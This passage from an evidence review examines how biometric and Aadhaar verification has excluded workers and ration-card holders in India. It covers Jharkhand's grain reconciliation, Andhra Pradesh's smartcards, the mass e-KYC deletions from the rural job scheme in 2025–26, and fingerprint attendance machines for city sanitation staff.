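Across the 17 districts that the sample represents, this comes to between 1.2 and 1.7 million additional people without rations in the first month, depending on when the districts outside the experiment got their machines. Adding the 300,000 from authentication gives the published total of 1.5 to 2 million people who lost access "at some point". Some of them may have missed only one month, so the total is not a count of people permanently cut off. Nor is it the number of people whose fingerprints failed, since most of them lost rations because of the way the state handled old stock.

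Some cardholders also gave their fingerprints for more grain than they received. This was possible because a fingerprint confirms that someone came to the shop, but not how much grain she received. The cardholders had a reason to go along with this, since a dealer who recorded fewer sales would get less grain the next month.

Dealers and cardholders both complained, and the state suspended reconciliation after four months. It brought the policy back in August 2018.

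### Cancelled cards

Officials were meanwhile deleting ration cards. In March 2017 Jharkhand's chief secretary announced that every card without a linked Aadhaar number would become void on 5 April. In the ten study districts, officials deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018, about 6% of the total and three times the proportion deleted in the previous two years. They deleted 36% of the cards that had no linked number at the start and 2% of those that had one.

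The Wire reported that officials had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards in the researchers' sample, and that only 26 of those were fake. The other 88% belonged to real households, although the state described the deleted cards as fake.

Cards with a missing link were more likely to be fake. About 12% of the cancelled cards were fake, compared with at most 3% of all cards, so a cancelled card was at least four times as likely to be fake as one picked at random. But because fake cards were so rare, about seven in eight of the cancelled cards were still genuine.

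"Real" here means the household existed. Some of these families may have been too well off to qualify, and the researchers did not check. The economists Drèze, Khera and Somanchi acknowledge this but expect such families to be a small minority, because most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible. They add that officials did not tell the cardholders, and that the state has never released the list despite repeated requests.

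The best-known case is Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017. Activists and neighbours said she had been asking for rice, but the government blamed malaria. The Wire reported that the state's food minister confirmed officials had cancelled the family's ration card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

### The 2017 survey

Drèze, Khalid, Khera and Somanchi published *Pain without Gain?*, a survey of the same programme, before the results of the experiment came out. They interviewed 890 randomly chosen households in 32 villages across eight districts in June 2017. Of the 32 shops serving these households, 18 checked fingerprints online, seven used the machines offline and the rest had no Aadhaar check.

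The team concluded that the biometric machines caused exclusion and hardship, especially for widows, older people and manual workers. About 7% of households, mainly elderly couples and widows living alone, had no member with an Aadhaar number. Customers of shops with online checks made 1.5 trips a month, compared with 1.1 at offline shops. Both groups bought about 93% of the grain due to them, so the online check did not seem to reduce theft.

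RICE Institute's *Aadhaar, biometrics and the PDS in Jharkhand* points out that a purchase needed the machine, the fingerprint reader, the Aadhaar server and the internet connection to work at the same moment. Other people never reached the machine. The Quint described some whom the team met: a man who couldn't get an Aadhaar number because he had no other proof of identity, a woman who couldn't walk to an enrolment booth, and another whose pension had stopped because of a typing error.

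The survey provides limited evidence of cause and effect. Shops were not assigned at random, so villages with online machines may have differed from the others to begin with. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar note in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022) that the team also left out shops that served more than one village or more than 250 cards, which tilted the sample towards small, remote places. They add that the survey had no records of how much grain the government sent to each shop, which are needed to measure leakage fully. Drèze and colleagues' later article repeats the finding about manual workers but gives no separate rate for them. The survey does describe who had trouble and why, which the larger study mostly does not.

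### What the two teams disagree about

In September 2020 Drèze and colleagues published a critique of the Jharkhand experiment on the website Ideas for India, and Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar replied in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*. The two teams agree on more than their tone suggests. Both found that authentication alone forced cardholders to make extra trips and excluded some of them, without reducing leakage. Both also accept that most of the cancelled cards belonged to real households.

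The dispute is about reconciliation. Muralidharan and colleagues say it reduced leakage but seriously harmed cardholders. Drèze and colleagues call it a fiasco. Drèze told The Wire that claiming success was like shooting at a car's tyres and "counting the reduced traffic as a bonus".

Muralidharan and colleagues have much the better case on what caused the sudden drop in July 2017. They attribute it to reconciliation, and nobody has offered another explanation that fits. They did not randomise reconciliation, which started everywhere at once, but deliveries of rice and wheat fell sharply that month, while deliveries of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, did not. The fall was also larger in shops that the lottery had assigned to start using the machines earlier.

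Drèze and colleagues are more persuasive on whether the drop in measured leakage reflects less theft. The researchers measured leakage as the grain sent to shops minus the grain that households received. Suppose the dealer with 120 stored sacks is honest. While he was setting aside 15 sacks a month, his measured leakage was 15. In July he receives nothing and hands out 85 sacks from the store, so his measured leakage is minus 85. It has fallen by 100 sacks even though he never stole any.

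Dealers had presumably sold much of the surplus, so some of the July drop was a loss to those who had been dishonest. But that loss penalized past theft, and it did not last. In the working paper's estimates, leakage in the early areas was about 32 rupees above its earlier trend by the fourth month, while households were still receiving less than before. Muralidharan and colleagues reply that the state had by then stopped enforcing the policy properly. That may well be true, but then nobody observed the effects of sustained enforcement.

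They did try to estimate it. Because the lottery had given some shops much larger paper stocks than others, they could calculate what would have happened to a shop that started from zero. With this "clean slate", they estimated that leakage would have fallen by 77% and households would have lost nothing. Drèze and colleagues call the calculation speculative and the method doubtful. Calling the method doubtful seems too strong, since a lottery is about as good a basis for such an estimate as economists get, and some shops really did have stocks close to zero. But the method assumes that nine more months with a machine affected the outcome only through the recorded stock, and dealers could also have used those months to learn how to game the records. The estimate is a good reason to try a clean-slate version, but only weak evidence that it would work.

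Drèze and colleagues also objected that newspaper articles and tweets about the study had presented the fall in leakage as an experimental result. Muralidharan and colleagues denied intending to mislead but accepted that they should have distinguished it from the experimental results. They had also emphasised the first month, when cardholders in the early areas bore a third of the cut, over the four-month average, which was half. They did so because the state followed its own rules more closely at first. The four-month figures are probably a better guide to what the policy did to people.

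### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) reports the earlier experiment, which is more relevant to wages. It studied a biometric payment card that Andhra Pradesh introduced for pensions and for wages under MGNREGA, the rural job scheme. A lottery again decided which subdistricts went first. Of the 157 subdistricts in the study, home to about 19 million people, 112 got the cards after a first survey in 2010 and 45 waited until after a second survey in 2012.

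Previously, workers travelled to a post office to collect their wages, which took nearly two hours on average. Many, especially those who couldn't read, left their passbooks with the field assistant, the official who ran the worksite. He withdrew their money and handed it out in the village. He also kept the attendance register, so he could add days that nobody had worked and take the pay for them.

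Under the new system, a bank's agent paid out cash in the village. The agent was supposed to be a local woman with no family ties to village officials. The worker put her card into a handheld device, which asked for a randomly chosen finger and compared it with the prints stored on the card. The check needed neither an Aadhaar number nor a connection to a central server. Choosing the finger at random is hard on people with worn hands, who do best with the one finger that scans well, so the agent's response when the device failed mattered a great deal.

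The results were good on nearly every measure. Collecting a payment took 22 minutes less. Workers in the comparison areas waited 34 days for their wages, although the law allowed 14. The new system cut the wait by six to ten days. Weekly earnings from the scheme rose by 35 rupees per household, or 24%, while government spending stayed about the same. Pensioners received 5% more.

Since spending had not changed, the extra money must have come out of leakage, which fell from about 31% of job-scheme spending to 18%. The researchers had to adjust that estimate because they had sampled individual job cards, and households had an average of 1.9 cards each in the official records. The adjustment makes the estimate less precise. A fall that large would appear by chance about 11% of the time, so it is less certain than the rise in workers' reported earnings.

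Most of the theft that stopped had involved officials claiming wages in the names of real job-card holders who had done no work and knew nothing about the claims. Once these people had smartcards, nobody could collect wages in their names without their fingerprints. The share of job cards with official payments but no reported earnings fell by about eight percentage points, from 26%.

The share of households that got work rose by seven percentage points, from 42%, despite a reasonable fear that officials would lose interest in running a scheme they could no longer steal from. Muralidharan and colleagues think officials still had a fixed budget to spend and, because they could no longer report invented work for absent people, gave those people real work.

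Nine in ten job-scheme workers who answered said they preferred the new system, although 60% worried that the reader would not work on payday. The researchers did not ask people who had received a card but never used it. If all of them had preferred the old system, approval would still have been 80%.

The researchers also checked whether anyone was worse off. At every point in the distribution, from the lowest-paid households to the highest, households in the smartcard areas did at least as well as those elsewhere. This is reassuring, but some individuals could still have lost out, because one worker's gain can offset another's loss in this comparison.

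### Why did the two states get different results?

**Local payment.** The smartcard programme changed both the identity check and the place of payment. To separate the two effects, Muralidharan and colleagues compared people with and without cards in the villages that had switched. Both groups saved about 33 minutes per payment, so the time saving came from having an agent in the village. Leakage fell only for people with cards, so the fingerprint check seems to have reduced theft. However, the comparison was not random, and the people with cards were probably the more active workers. In Jharkhand, ration customers had to go through the identity check, but their journey was no shorter.

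**Manual payment.** After two years, only about half of the payments in the smartcard areas went to people with cards. In villages that had switched to the new system, the agent paid everyone else in cash against a paper list. About a third of villages had not yet switched for job-scheme wages and still paid them the old way. The state also had generous arrangements for people whose cards or fingerprints failed, such as taking an ink print on paper or having a trusted official vouch for them. In Jharkhand the fallback was a text message, which was little use to the many people whose Aadhaar record had no correctly linked phone number.

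The survey found that 11% of sampled job-scheme households in the comparison areas were ghosts. The smartcards did not reduce that share significantly, probably because people without cards could still be paid manually. A state that restricted manual payment more tightly might have caught more ghosts. Even so, Andhra Pradesh reduced leakage by around two fifths with half of its payments outside the biometric system. The researchers estimated that the theft prevented in the job scheme was worth nine times what the smartcard programme cost.

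Andhra Pradesh had worked on the cards for about four years in other districts before the experiment began, and its contractors had solved many of the early problems. Jharkhand moved faster, passing 90% coverage within six months, although nearly a quarter of households had no linked number shortly before the rollout.

In Andhra Pradesh, the money that officials could no longer steal went to workers, while in Jharkhand the government kept it by sending less grain. Muralidharan and colleagues consider this the main difference between the two states. They explain that Andhra Pradesh set out to improve the service and Jharkhand to save money, and that each state's rules about overrides and speed followed from its goal.

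They could be right, but two states are a small sample, and the programmes also differed in the benefit, the technology and the kind of theft. Drèze and colleagues conclude instead that offline smartcards are more dependable than online Aadhaar checks. But the Jharkhand experiment found no greater harm in places with a weak signal, or where the machines worked online. The state had not assigned those settings at random, so the point isn't settled.

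The best evidence that fallbacks matter more than the type of card comes from Krishna district in Andhra Pradesh, which used Aadhaar and had a strong fallback. Village revenue officers there could approve a transaction when the technology failed. Aadil and colleagues surveyed 556 recipients in the district in 2018 and 2019. About 2% reported losing rations because of a technology failure, and officials resolved most such problems quickly, according to Muralidharan and colleagues. Krishna is the richest district in the state, though, and the survey had no comparison group.

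### From payday to the worksite

The smartcard experiment is the best evidence for the government's view that identity checks can stop people from stealing workers' wages. But it checked fingerprints only when workers were paid, while field assistants still recorded attendance on paper. If the match failed on payday, the records still showed that the worker had earned the money, and the agent could pay her manually. A failed face match at the worksite, however, can leave a worker with no record that she worked.

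The experiment therefore can't show how many workdays honest workers would lose to a daily face check. The Jharkhand experiment can't either, because families there collected food about once a month and could send another member. Both experiments used fingerprints, and neither measured how often the equipment rejected the right person.

A payday check still allows one kind of fraud, in which a cardholder stays at home and agrees to split the wage with an official. She will willingly give her fingerprint when the money comes, so only a check at the worksite could catch her. How much face matching adds to a payday check depends on how common these deals are, but the smartcard study does not separate them from other fraud.

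Some research on attendance itself is encouraging. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a study by Bossuroy and colleagues, which found that fingerprint checks at tuberculosis clinics helped patients keep to their treatment and reduced false reporting by staff. Other results depend on who runs the scheme. In schools run by a charity, time-stamped photographs combined with bonus pay improved teachers' attendance. When a government took over a similar scheme for nurses, people with an interest in the old system undermined it, according to the review of earlier work in *Building State Capacity*. Only a trial of NMMS, the job scheme's attendance app, could establish whether it is more like the schools' scheme or the nurses' scheme.

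Such a trial would need interviews with workers as well as spending records. In Andhra Pradesh, spending stayed flat while theft fell sharply. In Jharkhand, spending fell and officials took this as proof of less theft, but part of the fall was food that families had not received. Complaints can also mislead. Muralidharan and colleagues write that junior officials in Andhra Pradesh exaggerated the cards' faults so persistently that the state's leaders nearly scrapped them, while many officials in Jharkhand dismissed accurate reports of exclusion as the work of activists who disliked Aadhaar. A fall in the wage bill after July 2026 could mean that there were fewer fake workers or that the app failed to recognise more real ones.

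Face authentication became the rule across rural India on the same day, so there are no areas without it for comparison. States could still test different responses to a failed match. In randomly chosen blocks, the worksite supervisor could mark a rejected worker present if two co-workers vouched for them, while the other blocks kept the current rules. Interviews and surprise visits in both groups would show how many additional paid days the change gave to people who had worked and to people who hadn't.

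## Have India's rural workers lost work or wages to verification since 2022?

Some rural workers have lost work or wages to verification since 2022, but nobody has counted them. Most of the evidence is totals from the job scheme's own database. The number of workers on the scheme's rolls fell sharply during several drives to impose a new Aadhaar requirement. The totals don't show how many of the people dropped were genuine workers, or whether failed fingerprint or face checks contributed to the declines.

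The scheme counts registered and active workers separately. Registered workers are all the people listed on job cards, including many who haven't worked in years. Active workers have worked in the current financial year or the three before it, so removing one of them is more likely to cost someone wages. In West Bengal, where the scheme provided no work in 2025–26, there were 25.3 million registered workers but only 12,672 active ones in mid-July 2026, according to state tables compiled by LibTech India.

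### The rush to link Aadhaar numbers

Officials removed 14.9 million workers from the rolls in 2021–22 and 55.3 million in 2022–23, according to figures given to Parliament and cited by LibTech India. A news-agency report reposted by the tax website TaxTMI gives 54.8 million for 2022–23, citing a written reply by the ministry. By either count, removals in 2022–23 were more than three and a half times those of the year before. LibTech India estimates that about 90 million workers came off the rolls over three financial years. In Andhra Pradesh alone, officials deleted nearly 7.8 million in 2022–23.

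LibTech India blames the deletions on the push for ABPS, which sends wages to whichever bank account is linked to a worker's Aadhaar number. Officials often recorded "not willing to work" as the reason for a deletion without holding the village meeting the law requires, so no one could contradict a false entry there. Some of the entries may have been true, since people who had registered during the pandemic had presumably gone back to other jobs.

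The yearly totals fit the timing of ABPS only loosely. *MGNREGA as a Technological Laboratory* (Bheemarasetti, De and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ministry announced on 30 January 2023 that ABPS would become compulsory two days later, when only 43% of workers were eligible for it. The announcement came ten months into the financial year in which removals peaked, so many of the removals probably came before it. However, the ministry had been telling officials to link Aadhaar numbers to job cards since 2017, and they were under pressure to do so well before any deadline. The ministry postponed the 2023 deadline several times, eventually to 1 January 2024. Eight months later, 28% of all registered workers were still ineligible.

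These removals are not evidence about worn fingerprints, because ABPS depends on clerical links between records. A labourer with perfect fingerprints could lose her place if a clerk spelled her name differently in two records.

### Did ABPS get wages to workers faster?

The ministry has said that ABPS is more efficient, more transparent and less prone to rejected payments. Bheemarasetti and colleagues tested the claims about speed and rejections on 31.36 million wage payments from 2021–22, when both ABPS and ordinary transfers to an account number were in use. They picked one block at random in each district of ten states and downloaded the record of every payment there. They then measured how long the central government took to pay after local officials signed the payment order. It is supposed to pay within seven days.

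| | Ordinary transfer | ABPS |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in the sample | 18.94 million | 12.41 million |
| Paid within 7 days | 36% | 39% |
| Paid within 15 days | 56% | 61% |
| Rejected | 2.85% | 2.10% |

The 15-day figures come from the researchers' summary in The Wire. ABPS looks slightly better on every line, but its users may have lived in states that paid faster anyway or worked in months when more money was available. After adjusting for the state, the quarter, the worker's caste category and the number of payments, the researchers found no statistically significant difference in payment speed or rejections.

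That doesn't prove that the two methods performed identically. The main analysis grouped the 31 million payments into at most 240 averages, so it has a wide margin of error. For payment within seven days, the estimate is compatible with anything from ABPS being about five percentage points worse to four points better. The method could detect larger effects, such as a gap of about nine points in favour of workers from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, two officially recognised disadvantaged groups, in the same year, when the ministry was processing wages separately by caste category. Any gain from ABPS was therefore probably modest.

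The people paid through ABPS in 2021–22 were those whose Aadhaar links already worked. Making ABPS compulsory brought in harder cases, whose payments may be rejected more than 2.1% of the time. The rejection rate also excludes wages paid into the wrong account. Rural workers often have several bank accounts, and ABPS may pay into one they have forgotten. It sometimes pays another person. The database records both as successful payments, and even the computer operator at the block office usually can't see which account received the money. The operator could correct an ordinary account number locally, but ABPS errors are harder to fix because the system is centralised.

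Bheemarasetti and colleagues argue that wages were late mainly because the central government ran short of money. Payments slowed around September 2021, when the year's funds were running out, and again in February and March. A better payment route can't speed up wages when funds are short.

The ministry has also credited Aadhaar with saving 334.75 billion rupees in the job scheme by March 2021. In reply to a freedom-of-information request for its method, the ministry said it had assumed savings of 10% of each year's wages. Aadhaar may well have saved money, but this figure doesn't measure how much.

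### Five weeks of e-KYC

The mass removals had stopped by the middle of 2025. The Indian news agency PTI (2025), reporting on another LibTech India study, said deletions fell in 2024–25 and stayed low until September 2025. Scroll reported that officials added 9.88 million workers and deleted 1.52 million in the first half of the 2025–26 financial year.

On 26 September the ministry told every state to complete e-KYC, the one-time check that links a job card to Aadhaar, for all workers by the end of October. Between 10 October and 14 November, officials deleted about 2.7 million workers and added about 1.05 million. The weekly rate of deletion was roughly nine times that of the previous six months. About 1.59 million of the deletions were in Andhra Pradesh, but even without that state the weekly rate was nearly four times the earlier national rate.

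A separate LibTech India report found that Andhra Pradesh's registered workers fell from 12.47 million to 11.05 million (11.4%) between 8 October and 19 November, and its active workers from 9.64 million to 9.02 million (6.4%). These falls are net of new registrations, so the number of workers deleted may have been higher. India's net loss of active workers over a slightly shorter period was also about 600,000, so additions and deletions of active workers in the rest of the country must have roughly cancelled out.

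According to LibTech India, officials deleted workers because it made their own performance look better. Their superiors checked district dashboards daily to see the percentage of workers who had completed e-KYC. If 800 of a village's 1,000 workers have completed the check, the rate is 80%. Deleting 100 of the other 200 raises it to 89% without verifying anyone else, and deleting all 200 raises it to 100%. LibTech India reports that frontline staff had also deleted workers to improve their figures during the ABPS drive.

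The district figures give this explanation some support. The last column below uses the October roll instead of the smaller November one. It assumes that the people who disappeared from the roll had not completed e-KYC, and it ignores new registrations.

| District | Fall in registered workers | Reported e-KYC completion | Completion on October's roll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annamayya | 27% | 82% | 60% |
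| Nellore | 15.5% | 73% | 62% |
| Krishna | 2% | 72% | 71% |
| YSR | 4% | 69% | 66% |
| Whole state | 11.4% | 79% | 70% |

Annamayya had one of the highest completion rates by the official measure, while LibTech India lists Krishna and YSR among the lagging districts. If the rates were calculated from the original roll, before deletions, Annamayya's would have been lower than both of theirs. But across the state, deletions could have added at most about nine points to the 79% completion rate, so most of it came from people who completed the check.

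Some places verified most of their workers with few deletions. Alluri Sitharama Raju district verified 89% of its active workers and lost only 0.5% of them. Tamil Nadu had verified 67.6% of its workers by mid-November, with just 30,529 deletions. Tamil Nadu's record is consistent with LibTech India's conclusion that e-KYC alone did not trigger the deletions in Andhra Pradesh. LibTech India attributes them to the combination of e-KYC, a very short deadline and heavy pressure from higher officials.

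The number of wrongful removals is much less certain. LibTech India says some removals were legitimate because workers had died, moved away for good or held duplicate cards. It believes a significant portion were not, because officials had skipped the notices and village meetings meant to establish who was ineligible. That suspicion is reasonable, but skipped procedures can't show whether a particular worker still lived in the village and wanted work.

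The report also lists what made e-KYC difficult that autumn: many workers had migrated for seasonal jobs, networks were weak, Aadhaar details were wrong, the app kept failing, and some faces and fingerprints did not match. It doesn't give the number of people affected by each problem. The unverified could include workers who were away at brick kilns in October as well as workers whose faces the software had rejected.

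### The fortnight of the new law

The rolls next shrank sharply when VB-G RAM G replaced MGNREGA on 1 July 2026. LibTech India compared the rolls of 29 June and 14 July and found that registered workers had fallen by a net 6.76 million, to 263.3 million, and active workers by 2.63 million, to 105.72 million. Both falls were about 2.5%.

Workers normally drop out of the active count when their last year of work becomes too old to qualify. That can't easily explain a fall in July, because the qualifying period is counted in financial years, which begin in April.

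The new law can't be the whole explanation, because it applied everywhere and most states barely changed. Telangana lost 14% of its active workers, Uttar Pradesh 7.8% and Bihar 6.6%, and together they accounted for 81% of the national fall. Madhya Pradesh, with almost nine million active workers, lost about 5,000, and Kerala gained 3,000. State officials' actions or errors in transferring those states' records must account for most of the difference between states. LibTech India does not claim to know which, and notes that it has only counts on two dates, with no record of why any worker disappeared.

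The national total of active workers had recovered by autumn. An official statement reported in IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026) put it at 108.8 million on 24 October, about 3.1 million more than in mid-July and slightly more than before the new law. Officials may have restored the missing workers, or others may have registered and found work while the missing ones stayed off the roll. Only a list of individual workers could show which happened. Given the recovery, the July fall should not be described as the permanent exclusion of 2.6 million workers.

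### How many workers are still unverified?

e-KYC has gone quickly for active workers. The ministry said that 56% had completed it by 21 November 2025, PTI reported. By the following spring 90.5% had, leaving 9.5 million without it, according to NREGA Sangharsh Morcha (2026), which published LibTech India's figures for the full financial year. At the end of August the rate was 94.88%, with about 5.7 million active workers unverified, as The Wire (2026) reported from an article in The Hindu.

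These August figures don't quite fit together. If 5.12% of active workers were unverified and there were 105.7 million active workers, as in mid-July, the backlog would be 5.4 million. The ministry's own figures, 102.7 million verified out of 108.4 million, leave 5.7 million, only about 300,000 more. The 108.4 million total matches the roll of 29 June, so either the ministry was using the total from before the new law, or the count had already recovered by late August.

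The mismatch is much larger for registered workers. The Wire reports that 71% had completed e-KYC, but the ministry's total of 158.9 million verified workers is 60% of July's roll. Both figures could be right only if the roll had shrunk to about 224 million, a loss of another 39 million people in six weeks. There is no other sign of such a fall, so the figures probably use different dates or definitions. The ministry's total looks more reliable because it continues the trend from the spring, when about 139 million workers had completed e-KYC.

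| Date | Active workers | Completed e-KYC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2025 | not given | 56% | PTI |
| Spring 2026 | about 100 million (implied) | 90.5% | NREGA Sangharsh Morcha |
| 29 June 2026 | 108.4 million | not given | LibTech India |
| 14 July 2026 | 105.7 million | not given | LibTech India |
| Late August 2026 | 108.4 million | about 95% | The Wire; ministry |
| 24 October 2026 | 108.8 million | not given | IANS |

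The 5.7 million unverified workers are spread unevenly across states. By late August, Tamil Nadu had verified 99.3% of its active workers and Rajasthan 95.7%, compared with 90.4% in Andhra Pradesh and 89.2% in Bihar. The unverified workers were still on the roll, which shows that officials had not deleted everyone who missed the check.

### The ministry's replies

The ministry denies that verification has deprived people of work. When LibTech India published its count of deletions in November 2025, senior officials denied any link between the deletions and e-KYC and said the ministry had issued a standard procedure for removing workers, Madhyamam reported. In its public statement, the ministry called the verification of job cards a "continuous process" and e-KYC a "simple, reliable, accurate and efficient" way to do it. It added that 99.67% of active workers already had an Aadhaar number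 linked to their records.

The ministry replied more fully in late August 2026, after newspapers reported the 5.7 million unverified workers. Civilsdaily's *All workers shifted to VB-G RAM G; e-KYC is not mandatory*, published on an exam-preparation site, summarizes the reply. The ministry said it had moved every MGNREGA worker to the new scheme, whether or not they had completed e-KYC. It described e-KYC as a way to keep the database accurate, not a condition of the legal right to ask for work, and said workers whose checks were pending could use an exception route. By its account, some 21.1 million workers had been offered jobs under the new scheme, and everyone who asked for work had been offered it. It also said that the states were responsible for completing e-KYC and that the check ordinarily took less than 30 seconds.

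The complaint from Andhra Pradesh was that officials had ignored the procedure, so the fact that one exists is a weak answer. The ministry's own rules do not allow officials to delete workers for failing to complete e-KYC, so any deletion for that reason broke them. The ministry can fairly reply that the states run the rolls and that most did not behave like Andhra Pradesh, but the ministry gave the states about five weeks to check everyone.

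The July fall is hard to reconcile with the claim that everyone was moved, unless transferring the records caused a temporary drop. October's recovery makes that explanation plausible. The ministry could resolve the question by publishing what happened to the 2.63 million.

A successful check may well take 30 seconds. The ministry has said that the scheme had more than 900,000 active worksites in July, so the 5.7 million people in the backlog would average about six per worksite, or three minutes of checking at each. Yet The Wire reports that in January the ministry asked the states to finish verifying all active workers within a week, and in February asked them to finish by the end of the month. If the backlog has outlasted those deadlines by half a year, the time a successful check takes does not explain the delay. Many of the 5.7 million may have died, migrated or lost interest in the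 scheme. Others have presumably tried and failed, but the ministry has not said how many.

Local officials don't always seem to treat e-KYC as optional. In February 2026 officials in Lakhisarai district, Bihar, said that more than 38,000 of its 135,106 active workers could lose access to work because their e-KYC was pending, according to Patna Press' *Over 38,000 Workers in Bihar Risk Losing MGNREGA Jobs* (2026). Such warnings continued after the ministry's August reply. In September the Hindi daily Jagran reported that 12,387 workers in Lakhimpur Kheri, Uttar Pradesh, might be struck off the portal for the same reason. The workers may have kept their places, but a labourer who hears such a warning has no reason to think the check is voluntary.

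### Fraud that survived the checks

The ministry's best argument for verification is that people are still stealing from the scheme. In August 2026, officials in Jaisalmer district, Rajasthan, reported more than 200,000 cases of duplicated attendance photographs, according to webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026). Each case is a reused photograph, so the figure doesn't mean there were 200,000 fake workers. The officials suspected irregularities worth tens of millions of rupees. That fits with each case being one day's pay, since 200,000 days at the scheme's average of roughly 267 rupees come to about 53 million rupees.

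The Hindi daily Amar Ujala reported that officials in Sant Kabir Nagar, Uttar Pradesh, moved in November to dismiss 24 people over irregular attendance and to strike off a mate (worksite supervisor) who had uploaded forged entries. Jairam Ramesh, an opposition politician who had earlier alleged false attendance in Beed, claimed that supervisors in Sant Kabir Nagar and neighbouring Gorakhpur had used cloned copies of the attendance app (webindia123, *How much sin BJP left to commit in name of Ram?*, 2026).

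The suspects in these cases are mostly the people who operate the app. A supervisor who can upload an old photograph of an absent worker can also fail to record a worker who is present, and the same local offices control who stays on the roll. Stricter checks on photographs should reduce false attendance records but would not help workers who are present and go unrecorded.

Fraud also makes the employment figures harder to interpret. If a crackdown removes 1,000 invented days of work from the records, recorded employment falls by 1,000 days, but no worker loses wages. Some of the decline since July may come from removing fake entries, and that part would be a success.

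### Why did the amount of work fall?

The scheme measures work in person-days, one person working for one day. In July 2026 it provided 77.6 million, down from 153.3 million a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *VB-G RAM G sees 50% drop in rural employment generation* (2026). The number of households that got work fell by 51%, from 14.2 million to about 7 million. According to another article in The Wire (2026), the ministry put July's total at around 90 million person-days, which would still be a fall of about 41%.

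Removals from the roll can explain only a small part of the fall in person-days. In July 2025 the scheme provided about 1.4 person-days for each active worker. If all 2.63 million people who left the active roll would otherwise have worked at that rate, they would account for 3.7 million person-days, or about 5% of the fall. If officials had also turned away all 5.7 million active workers without e-KYC, both groups would account for about 16%. The share could be higher if these people worked more than average, but many of them had probably stopped working before July.

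Verified workers could also have lost more days to face checks at the worksite. But to explain the remaining 64 million person-days, the app would have had to eliminate about 45% of all days worked nationwide. That is more than the 30–40% of workers whose attendance reportedly went wrong in one troubled district of Andhra Pradesh. Households that got work also averaged about 11 days each in both Julys. That average would probably have fallen if the app had been rejecting people at random, but it could have stayed level if whole households had been shut out or had given up, so it is not conclusive.

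Officials attributed the fall to the "Agriculture Pause Period", a provision of the new law that lets states suspend works when farms need labour. July is a sowing month in much of India, and MGNREGA had no such pause, so the provision is a credible explanation for much of the fall. It would not explain a fall that continued after the pause ended. The Wire adds that half of India's districts had too little rain that summer, which normally increases demand for work under the scheme.

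Most states also have a financial reason to open fewer worksites, regardless of how well the app recognises faces. They must now pay 40% of the scheme's costs, along with everything above an allocation set by the central government. At least three states, two of them run by the ruling party, have complained about the burden. The ministry replies that its budget of 956.92 billion rupees for 2026–27 is "the highest ever for any rural employment programme", and that more than 98% of households asking for work were offered it. But that percentage can include only recorded requests. Bheemarasetti and colleagues cite press reports that under the old law the ministry had told local officials to stop generating work when funds ran low.

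The decline also began before e-KYC. Person-days fell by 11.7% between April and September 2025, while deletions were low, PTI reported. Reddy told Parliament in *Regarding reported fall in rural employment generation in Andhra Pradesh under MGNREGS* that the state's person-days fell by 13.6% over the same months. In Telangana, person-days fell most in the first quarter of the financial year, by 48.8%. In the last quarter, when e-KYC was well under way, they were 2.1% higher than a year earlier, Deccan Herald reported.

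Nationally, though, the decline became steeper after e-KYC began. Over the whole of 2025–26, person-days fell by 21.5%, from 2.68 billion to 2.11 billion, according to LibTech India (2026). Subtracting the April–September figures leaves a fall of about 34% in the second half of the year. That fall is equally consistent with harm from e-KYC, tight money, or officials winding down a scheme that Parliament was about to replace. LibTech India warns that its data can't identify the cause.

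Workers lost income that year, whatever the cause. The scheme's wage bill fell by 17%, from 678 billion to 563 billion rupees, although the average daily wage rose. Average annual earnings for households that still had work fell from about 12,700 rupees to 11,500. Another 4.4 million households dropped out of the scheme's employment figures, and the number that worked the full 100 days fell from 3.7 million to 2.2 million.

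### Workers turned away

The direct evidence of exclusion comes from fieldwork in villages. During the 2025 e-KYC drive, LibTech India's field teams found that officials in some places were refusing work to anyone who hadn't completed e-KYC. They found the same in early 2026, after the ministry had added face verification to the process. Some workers couldn't finish because the phone or the network failed, the camera didn't capture a usable image, or no trained person was there to help. Others had been away when the officials came.

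These reports show, as the totals can't, that some people who were on the roll and wanted to work did not get work because of a verification step. They also show that the ministry's assurances did not reach every village. A worker refused this way may never appear in the figures. If nobody records her request, it does not count toward the number of households that asked for work, and her name may stay on the roll as an active worker for up to three more years.

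LibTech India doesn't say how many workers its teams met, how they chose the villages, or how many of the refusals followed a failed face match. The group campaigns against compulsory e-KYC, so it had a reason to look for refusals, though the ministry has not disputed its counts. A random sample of the 5.7 million unverified workers would be more informative. Interviewers could ask each worker in the sample whether they had tried the check, what had gone wrong, and whether anyone had since refused them work.

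## What happens when other employers and agencies verify workers biometrically?

Indian city governments, the national retirement fund and app companies also use biometric checks to decide who can work or be paid. They rarely publish failure rates, but some of their cases include details that the rural job scheme's totals lack. In one case, a company had to explain to a British tribunal each step that led it to shut out a courier.

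### City sweepers and the attendance machine

Cities had good reason to check who was turning up. A Delhi official told Scroll.in that some sanitation workers marked three or four days' attendance in a single day, and residents' associations complained that others signed the register and left. In Hyderabad, agencies that supplied outsourced workers had been collecting pay for people who didn't exist, according to The Hindu. In 2017 the city bought 1,200 fingerprint machines, each of which worked only inside its supervisor's area, and required workers to scan three times a day. Officials said this could save up to 400 million rupees a year. But a sweeper with worn fingerprints could fail any of the three daily scans and have her attendance go unrecorded.

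Delhi's sanitation workers said their work left them with fingerprints that biometric machines couldn't read. "I am a sincere worker. Why should I lose my salary?" one of them, Ashok Kumar, asked. A union president wanted the machines to scan workers' eyes as well.

Mumbai's city corporation introduced fingerprint attendance in autumn 2017 and announced that it would cut the salaries of people who didn't use it. Hansa Jadhav, an employee, had prints too poor for the machine to read, and as a result she still hadn't received her November salary by 20 December, according to DNA's *Fingerprint, iris issues affect Aadhaar work, impact salaries* (2017). In December the corporation decided to cut the pay of about 4,000 employees for not marking attendance. That total could include people like Jadhav, people who chose not to use the machine and people who were absent, because the attendance log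 doesn't distinguish between them.

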